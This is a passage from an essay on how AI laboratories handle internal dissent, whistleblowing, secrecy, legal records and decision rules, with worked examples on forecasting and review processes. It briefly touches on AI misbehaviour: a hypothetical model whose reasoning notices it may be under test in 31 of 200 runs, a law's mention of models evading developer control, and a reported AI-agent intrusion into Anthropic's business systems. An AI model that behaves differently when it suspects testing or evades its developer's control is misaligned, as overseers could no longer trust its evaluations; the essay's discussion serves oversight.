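Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half the signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity supports the claim that speaking was risky, since people who felt safe would presumably have used their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for offering few details about what the company had done wrong. The signers would have answered that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. Without those details, it is hard for an outsider to tell a serious warning from a vague one.

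Two months earlier, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. By Aschenbrenner's account, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the supposed leak was a planning document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive parts. The 2026 dispute is very similar. Safety researchers often need outside experts to check their work, and OpenAI still hadn't convinced its researchers that it had a clear rule for such reviews.

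The three dismissed in 2026 wrote that OpenAI had been open since its inception, which is hard to reconcile with the events of 2024. Wang interned there in 2019 and returned in 2025, and Balesni helped found another research organization in 2023, so neither was describing that period from firsthand experience. The culture may have improved after the exit agreements ended, or the three may have had unusually good managers.

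### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and may not punish them for doing so.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a type listed in the act, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's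 control.

She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the act who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof helps in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where the employer has most of the evidence about its motives.

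Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. The monthly updates should make it harder for companies to ignore reports the way hospitals often did.

The protection has large gaps. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else. Journalists, outside evaluators and other AI companies aren't on the list of people she may tell. SB 53 therefore wouldn't have protected Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's with other companies, whatever they said. (Older whistleblower laws may protect some other reports, mainly reports to authorities or managers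 about illegal conduct.)

Reporting a flawed safety test is a borderline case under the act. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a researcher could report a flaw if she reasonably believed the company had published a safety report that hid it. If she only thinks the test is weak and her manager disagrees, the act probably doesn't cover her, although such disagreements are more common and are the ones a laboratory most needs to have.

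The act also offers less protection than the "right to warn" signers asked for, because it doesn't cover someone who goes to the public when other methods fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists. Their request suggests they didn't think the law already protected these employees enough.

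### Research secrets and need-to-know rules

A laboratory that wanted an archive like Bridgewater's would have to relax some of its security rules. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a sensitive project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared to know about it. A new training method can save a company a lot of computing power, and an employee can explain the main idea to a competitor in a few sentences.

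These rules reduce leaks by limiting who has access to a project, which also reduces the number of people who could notice a mistake. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw in the project's safety test and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its methods.

| People with access | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
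| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,500 | almost 100% | 97% |

Going from 20 people to 300 greatly improves the chance of finding the flaw, but going from 300 to the entire company hardly improves it and makes a leak nearly certain. The numbers are invented, and employees differ far more in what they notice and whom they talk to than this example assumes. But the pattern is likely to hold, because one good critic is enough to find a flaw and each additional person could leak.

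A leak also makes colleagues suspect one another. On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. The three dismissed employees denied being the source and wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Researchers who had openly worried about monitoring were obvious suspects, whether or not they had talked to a reporter. Someone with the same worry today might choose to keep it private.

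Companies can also use secrecy as a respectable reason to hold back embarrassing results. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about risks, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Researchers there told the newspaper that the company had also become more reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini model look worse than competitors' models. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a paper because it would help a rival or because it would embarrass the company.

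### Internal records in lawsuits

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed AI without adequate safeguards and had "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In an American civil case, each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents, and a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve them. If an engineer is recorded calling a safety test worthless, the recording could help her colleagues, but the company's opponents could also use it in a lawsuit two years later.

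Plain speaking can end up quoted in court. In a copyright case over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites, a federal judge's 2025 ruling quoted chief executive Dario Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The phrase didn't decide the outcome, but more corporate language would have given the judge less to quote.

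In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the most powerful people at the company, sent independent board members a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email, but news of it got out, and he had to answer questions about it under oath in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that he had sent it that way because he was afraid it would leak.

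Companies can teach employees to write less. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google, DeepMind's parent, had trained its staff to avoid phrases that might look bad in an antitrust case. For years it had also deleted many internal chats after 24 hours. Lawyers could give an AI laboratory's staff similar advice about words like "unsafe".

Records can also protect a company by showing that it heard a warning and dealt with it. The most damaging records are of warnings that managers ignored. This should encourage managers to act on warnings, but it gives those who don't intend to act an equally strong reason to keep the conversation off the record.

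### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral, they reached meeting transcripts, pay and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

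Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that customer conversations, source code and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) were never exposed. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the startup had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, in which case the "under 12 hours" figure excludes much of the effort.

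Which material the agents reached matters most to a company thinking about recording its meetings. By Anthropic's account, its most valuable technical secrets were safe, while by Cathedral's, the exposed material included conversations between employees. A company can restrict model weights to the few people who need to handle them, but it can't protect an archive the same way if all staff are supposed to search it every week. The archive would also help a spy, who could learn from frank criticism which safeguards the staff thought were weak and which employees were unhappy.

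Bugging is another threat. Tangermann reports that police arrested a Saudi national accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room for OpenAI's executives. The man pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Bridgewater often recorded meetings in such rooms as a matter of policy. A laboratory that did the same would create recordings that a thief could steal without planting a device.

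### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

The nearest precedent for bringing Bridgewater's openness to a research organization is GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. Holden Karnofsky, the associate who had complained about the cafeteria peas, founded it in 2007 with his Bridgewater colleague Elie Hassenfeld. GiveWell went further than Bridgewater by publishing its reasoning, a list of its mistakes, and audio recordings of its board meetings, apart from confidential portions.

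One of the first entries on the list was serious. In late 2007 Karnofsky had praised GiveWell on internet forums without revealing who he was. When users of one forum exposed him, the board demoted him and fined him $5,000. The entry revealed little, because everyone who cared already knew about the incident by the time GiveWell listed it. But GiveWell kept it on its website for years, where any potential donor could find it. A company that listed its mistakes only for show would probably have taken it down.

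GiveWell had unusually good reasons to be open. It had no trade secrets, and it was asking strangers to trust its recommendations over those of thousands of charities. Its recommendations were worth following in large part because it published its reasoning.

GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy, which advised very wealthy donors on where to give, began with similar ambitions for openness but later scaled them back. Karnofsky explained why in a September 2016 post, *Update on How We're Thinking about Openness and Information Sharing*. He still thought GiveWell should explain nearly everything, but no longer thought Open Philanthropy should. It now aimed to share a lot, and much more than other funders did, without trying to be comprehensive.

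He gave several reasons. Open Philanthropy's projects had become more complicated, so explaining them to the public took more work. General readers couldn't get the full case, so most of the useful feedback came from specialists. The organization had also entered more controversial areas, where publishing information could cause trouble for the groups it funded.

Karnofsky's complaint was that openness produced too little to justify its drawbacks. None of the reasons he gave was that people were hiding their opinions or confessing only to safe mistakes. Outsiders have only his explanation, and an organization that had become less willing to face criticism might have given the same one. His explanation is believable, though, because he kept the fuller policy at GiveWell, where openness served a clear purpose.

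An AI laboratory faces the same difficulties more severely. Its work is harder to explain, its partners have more to lose, and it has secrets that a grant maker didn't have. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, so he has now seen the problem from inside a laboratory too. His experience at Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence against openness among a laboratory's own staff, because even an engineer on an unrelated project knows far more about AI than most readers of Open Philanthropy's website knew about its grants.

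## Which rules an AI research organization could adopt

A laboratory can adopt some of Bridgewater's or Netflix's rules without adopting all of them. When a rule did harm, the cause was usually other conditions at the company, such as who could hear a recording or who set the critic's pay. AI research organizations share most of these conditions but could change several.

Optimists point out that researchers criticize each other's work as part of their job. In *What Does It Mean to Give Well?* (Klein, 2025), GiveWell co-founder Elie Hassenfeld, who joined Bridgewater from college in 2004, compared the company to an academic environment where people argued a lot about ideas. He said he would tell his boss, one of the heads of the company, that he thought the boss was wrong, and the boss would listen. Anthropic's head of growth made a similar claim about his own company on a podcast in 2026.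 According to Digital Today, he said that he encourages employees to "argue with Dario" and that each of them has an open Slack channel for thinking aloud.

Hassenfeld's account is good evidence that a young employee who has a duty to speak up can challenge a boss. But he left in 2007, before Bridgewater's staff rated one another on iPads, and the firm was much smaller when he joined. He also said that people who disliked the culture left.

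Skeptics reply that a rule about speech does not change anyone's power, shares or work visa. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about AI laboratories, adds that working long hours at a for-profit company, among people paid the same way, makes it harder to think clearly about safety. If that is right, some researchers never form objections in the first place, and no rule about voicing them would help.

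Some second-hand evidence also suggests that researchers hold back. A reader's summary of case studies by Chris Lakin describes an AI lab where an anonymous tool drew ten times as many questions as people asked openly in meetings. Anonymity also makes idle questions easier to ask, so fear may not explain the whole gap. In another case, a researcher kept important technical disagreements quiet because they seemed too basic or might sound condescending, so protection from retaliation by a boss wouldn't have helped much.

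### Recordings and open archives

Recording made Bridgewater's meetings risky for employees because the people who could play the recordings also rated and dismissed staff. Managers at an AI laboratory have the same power, and lawyers and thieves would also want its recordings.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which makes the forum LessWrong, has tried a milder version. Its memo on internal practices, *Two can keep a secret if one is dead*, asks staff to put nearly all written communication in shared Slack channels, avoid direct messages and push back when outsiders ask for secrecy. It also asks that at least two staff members attend any important conversation with an outsider, so that what they learn spreads. But Lightcone does not record speech, its default way to communicate, so employees can still try out half-formed ideas without leaving a transcript.

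A reader of the memo went further, suggesting that small organizations record most spoken conversations and have AI transcribe them. The reader planned to push for this at their own small, "high-trust" workplace. Another reader replied that this was probably legally risky. The exchange continued with a complaint that any record can become a liability in a lawsuit, and a guess that this usually isn't worth much worry. That guess may be right for a small nonprofit, but it is a bad one for a laboratory that California is already suing.

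Lightcone's practices are also untested on decisions like a model release. A member of the LessWrong team wrote in *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* that Lightcone was not a high-reliability organization, meaning one whose culture suits complex systems where a single failure could be catastrophic.

A laboratory could record its decisions without recording its conversations. For each important decision, it would keep a page listing the question, the person who decided, the reasons, every objection with a reply, and the evidence that would reopen the matter. Objectors should write their own entries, because a manager who summarizes an objection can easily soften it. A court could still obtain the page, but the page would show that the laboratory heard a warning and answered it, and it wouldn't include everything people said before the decision.

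Open archives failed mainly because their audience grew to include people who could do harm with the material and little good. Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, explained that before GiveWell published a page, a staff member who hadn't written it would check its statements. He also noted that GiveWell could hardly discuss its own results without discussing how the charities it had recommended performed. A laboratory has the same difficulty internally, since an honest account of a failed safety test usually also describes somebody's work.

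Openness is harder in larger companies, even when they have no secrets to protect. Pike writes in *The Rise of Transparency* that open companies build trust faster and have less politics, but that beyond a certain scale a chief executive's idle remark can send a team off on an unimportant project.

A middle course is to open each sensitive project to critics from other teams. In the earlier invented example, each person with access has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking. Adding 100 outside critics to a 20-person project would then raise the chance of finding the flaw from 18% to 70%, and the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 11%. Whether the added risk is worth it depends on the project, but this is much better than opening the archive to 3,500 people.

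### Ratings of people

Of the rules an AI research organization could adopt, numerical ratings of people have the weakest case. Bridgewater's ratings went wrong because raters tended to follow one another and the founder, and because the scores then affected whose ratings and votes counted. Research organizations would probably have the same problem, since they have famous scientists whom junior colleagues would be reluctant to rate poorly.

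In an essay adapted from an internal document, Ben Kuhn, a manager at Anthropic, describes a way to achieve some of the same goals without such rules. He argues that in a company growing very fast, it is often reasonable for colleagues not to trust each other yet, because they have no evidence. For example, he hadn't fully trusted two of his managers to set their teams' plans, because they had joined about a week before. Two months later they were doing great, but if he had given them public, permanent dots in that first week, the low scores would still have counted.

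Kuhn recommends giving a person a trial task and watching it more closely than usual. This tests ability on actual work, though one manager still judges the result. He also advises people to give feedback even on matters that seem minor, and says he has often regretted keeping quiet. This is advice, with no penalty for ignoring it, so nobody has to invent a criticism.

### Weights from scored forecasts

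Weighted votes failed because the weights were poor. Bridgewater's weights depended partly on colleagues' opinions. A research organization can instead ask people to predict the results of experiments, run the experiments, and weight each person's vote by how accurate their predictions were.

The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

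$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability a person assigned to the event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two researchers, Mei and Tom, each forecast whether five experiments will work.

| Did it work? | Mei's forecast | Mei's score | Tom's forecast | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
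| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Average | | 0.148 | | 0.183 |

Mei and Tom were each on the right side four times out of five, so the weighting formula for yes-or-no votes would give them equal weight. Mei has the better Brier score because Tom was nearly certain when he was wrong.

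The score also rewards honesty. If Mei thinks an experiment has a 70% chance of working and says so, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she says 95% to please an enthusiastic boss, she can expect a worse score of 0.27. She may still decide that his goodwill matters more than her score, so the laboratory should hide individual forecasts until everyone has submitted one.

One simple method is to make each person's weight proportional to how far they beat 0.25. Mei beats it by 0.102 and Tom by 0.068, so her forecast counts about one and a half times as much as his. If she gives a new safety test a 30% chance of being sound and Tom gives it 80%, their weighted average is 50%. The unweighted average would be 55%, so the weights make little difference.

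Five forecasts are also far too few to show which of Mei and Tom forecasts better. If the gap and the scatter in the table stayed the same, the difference would exceed two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out luck, only after about 280 questions. At one question a week, that would take more than five years. A laboratory should therefore start everyone with equal weights and let the weights diverge slowly.

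There may also be little skill to find in predicting which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing which of two research ideas had worked better. Five specialists judged each pair, on topics they knew, and their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy rose to 60%.

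That 60% is weaker evidence of individual skill than it appears. If five people answer nine questions each by tossing a coin, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The specialists often agreed with one another, which makes a lucky top score less likely, but luck could still account for the entire improvement. But with so few pairs, their true accuracy as a group could also easily be 60%. They also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, whereas a researcher who has worked with a safety test for months should know more about it.

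Experts may be better at knowing when they can predict a result than at predicting it. *SciPredict* (2026) tested forecasts of experiments in the natural sciences, and human experts were right only about 20% of the time. They got 80% right on questions they considered feasible to predict and 5% on those they considered infeasible. This favors asking researchers for probabilities rather than votes, because someone who has no idea can answer 50% and let a confident colleague move the average.

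Someone outside the project should settle each forecasting question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions with results and found a large miss on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Many forecasters had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny, so they were partly predicting what laboratories would choose to report. They did better on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88% and the actual score was 81%. A manager inside a laboratory who can choose whether to run the deciding experiment can also protect his own forecasting score.

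An AI model's forecast would be a useful comparison. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict the effects of 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, though its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the results. It did very well on some tasks and much less well on others. (The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make things worse, which probably made the direction easier to guess.)

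A laboratory could give extra weight only to people who beat such a forecast over many questions. It shouldn't take the forecast from the model whose release is in dispute. No forecast can settle how much risk is acceptable, so people who agree that a test has a 30% chance of being flawed may still disagree about whether to launch.

### A duty to object

A general duty to criticize fails because an organization can't tell what criticism people are withholding, and this is as true of an AI laboratory as of a hedge fund.

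A narrower duty might work. Before a release, the laboratory would name a few reviewers for each safety test. Each would have to write either an objection or "no objection", and list what they had checked. A reviewer with no criticism could then fulfill the duty by saying so. The laboratory could verify whether reviewers had done the checks they listed and punish false claims, without having to guess whether anyone had kept doubts to themselves.

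The duty should also apply to the decision-maker, who would have to answer each objection in writing. Otherwise, reviewers would soon learn that writing "no objection" saves time and leads to the same decision.

An AI research organization could require leaders to keep their opinion of a disputed test to themselves until the objections are in. Kuhn writes that almost everyone at Anthropic is trying to build a mental "Dario simulator" to consult when Dario Amodei is too busy to ask. Kuhn recommends this because it lets people set priorities without constantly checking in. But a similar habit causes the problem in Prendergast's model of yes men, where a subordinate who can guess her boss's opinion shades her report toward it. The rule would still let leaders explain the company's strategy to everyone.

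### Dismissal, shares and visas

At both Bridgewater and Netflix, the person an employee criticized might also be the person who judged her conduct. AI laboratories share this condition more fully than any other. A senior researcher who loses her job may also forfeit a large amount of unvested stock, and a colleague on a work visa who loses his may have to leave the country if he can't soon find another sponsor.

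A laboratory could instead make it a dismissible offense to punish someone for a recorded objection, and have no rules about tone or silence. For a year after an objection, a manager could dismiss the objector only with the agreement of someone outside the manager's reporting line, who would check whether the reasons were unrelated to the objection. Some weak performers would file objections to protect themselves, so the outside reviewer could check whether complaints about their work came first.

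An outside review would also help colleagues judge a dismissal. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, the remaining staff had to choose between the company's account and the researchers' account. A reviewer could have stated whether the reasons for the dismissals were unrelated to the researchers' objections without publishing the details, though staff would have believed this only if they trusted the reviewer.

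The skeptics are right that none of this removes the leaders' power, but a company can change its share plan so that employees risk less by objecting. Suppose a researcher has $800,000 of unvested shares and thinks that objecting raises her chance of dismissal by three percentage points. Her expected loss is $24,000. If her contract lets her keep half the shares after any dismissal except for serious misconduct, the expected loss falls to $12,000. A long paid notice period would probably also give someone on a visa more time to find another sponsor.

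### The same decision under two sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a 120-person safety team has ten days before a launch. The new model passed its main safety test, but Priya, who joined eight months ago, notices that in 31 of 200 runs the model's written reasoning mentions the possibility of a test. Marcus, an engineer, knows that a colleague ran part of the test on an earlier version of the model. Neither knows what the other has found. Repeating the test, disguised as ordinary customer work, would take three days.

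Under Bridgewater's rules, the head of safety calls a recorded meeting and says he thinks the result is probably fine. Priya must voice her criticism, so she describes the 31 runs. This is a gain, because in many companies someone so new would say nothing. One colleague rates her highly for courage. Then a respected scientist calls the finding noise and gives her a 4 for judgment, and several others do the same.

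Marcus isn't sure his fact matters, and mentioning it would embarrass a colleague on a recording, so he criticizes the labels on a chart instead. His colleagues don't mark him down for withholding the fact, because they don't know he has it.

The team votes. Ten senior people have a weight of 5 each and the other 110 have a weight of 1.

| | Release on time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people | 8 | 2 |
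| Everyone else | 48 | 62 |
| Ordinary count | 56 | 64 |
| Weighted count | 88 | 72 |

Since the two counts conflict, the group discusses the question again. Nobody changes sides, so the weighted result normally decides the matter and the launch goes ahead. The senior people may well understand these tests better, but their ratings don't show that they do, and most of the 120 voters know almost nothing about this test.

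A defender of Bridgewater could argue that the head of safety might press people for doubts until Marcus spoke, or that the colleague who ran the test might hear the tape and correct the record. That is quite possible with a boss like the one Hassenfeld remembers, but it depends on the boss wanting to hear the objection.

Under the other design, the head of safety says nothing at first. A coordinator from another department sends the test data to 12 reviewers, including Priya and Marcus. Anyone else on the team may also reply. Within two days, each reviewer must write "no objection" or an objection with reasons, and estimate the chance that the model will misbehave at least twice as often in a disguised test. The coordinator publishes all the replies at once.

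Priya's estimate is 80%, Marcus's is 70%, and the other ten average 21%, so the overall average is 30%. Suppose a yes would mean the test is as weak as the detectable one in the earlier example, which caught 20% of dangerous models instead of 90%. On the same assumptions, a 30% chance of a yes raises the chance that this model is dangerous despite passing to 3.3%, three times what managers believed.

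The coordinator puts the two highest estimates at the top of the agenda for a short, unrecorded meeting, where the reviewers learn about the 31 runs and the earlier version of the model. When they forecast again, their average rises to 60%, and the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 5.5%. The head of safety now gives his opinion and orders the three-day repeat. He writes down his reasons and what result would delay the launch, and Priya and Marcus add their objections in their own words. If the repeat goes well, the launch can still happen on time.

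If he had refused instead, Priya could have gone to a confidential officer who reports to the board and to nobody involved in the launch. Unlike NASA's analysts, this officer would keep her name on file, ask for the transcripts and have to answer her by a fixed date. Colleagues might still guess who had reported the problem, because so few people had raised it.

If each reviewer spends three hours, the design takes 36 person-hours, compared with 120 for a one-hour meeting of the entire team. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the reviewers. If the coordinator had left out Marcus, and he hadn't volunteered, his fact would have stayed hidden under this design too.

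### A trial with planted errors

A laboratory could test such a design by introducing it to teams in random order. If it had 24 teams, all of them would continue as usual for one quarter, and then six randomly chosen teams would adopt the new rules each quarter until all had them. Random order prevents enthusiastic managers from choosing to go first. Comparing teams with and without the rules in the same quarter removes the effect of anything that changes for everyone, such as a rushed launch or a round of layoffs.

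*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes an earlier experiment of this size, a randomized trial with more than 1,000 teams in a global healthcare company. The trial tested encouraging managers to hold frequent one-to-one meetings. A later version of the paper reports that psychological safety rose when these meetings focused on employees' psychological needs. Regular one-to-one meetings would therefore be an easy addition to any of these rules. But psychological safety is a belief, so a laboratory also needs to know whether people report errors.

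To measure that, it has to know how many errors there were. A small audit group could plant some, such as a wrong figure in a test summary or a chart that leaves out the failed runs. The group would put half in documents by junior staff and half in documents by senior staff, and correct any that nobody reported within a week. All staff would know that the group sometimes does this, and authors would agree in advance without knowing which of their documents the group would alter.

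The total number of reports isn't enough, as this invented example shows.

| Errors reported | Old rules | New rules, first possibility | New rules, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| By junior authors (100 planted) | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| By senior authors (100 planted) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The total rises by a quarter in both cases. In the first, the only change is that people correct their juniors more often, which is one sign of performed candor. In the second, they report twice as many of their seniors' errors, which is the change the laboratory wanted.

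If each team has five senior errors a quarter, there would be 60 errors in teams with the new rules and 60 in teams without them during the quarter when half the teams have the rules. A rise from 20% to 40% would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the trial could probably detect it. The trial could easily miss a smaller improvement, especially if a few outspoken people make most of the reports in their teams.

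Planted errors have the same weakness as safety tests that a model can recognize. An employee who suspects that the audit group altered her boss's summary takes little risk by pointing out the mistake, so she may be more willing to report it than a real one. The group should therefore plant few errors. It should also count genuine errors that come to light later, and check who could have seen each one and whether anyone had reported it.

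A year later, the laboratory should compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who reported senior colleagues' errors with those of similar colleagues who reported none. If those who reported errors have done worse, their colleagues will probably notice, and reports about senior people may fall again after the trial ends.
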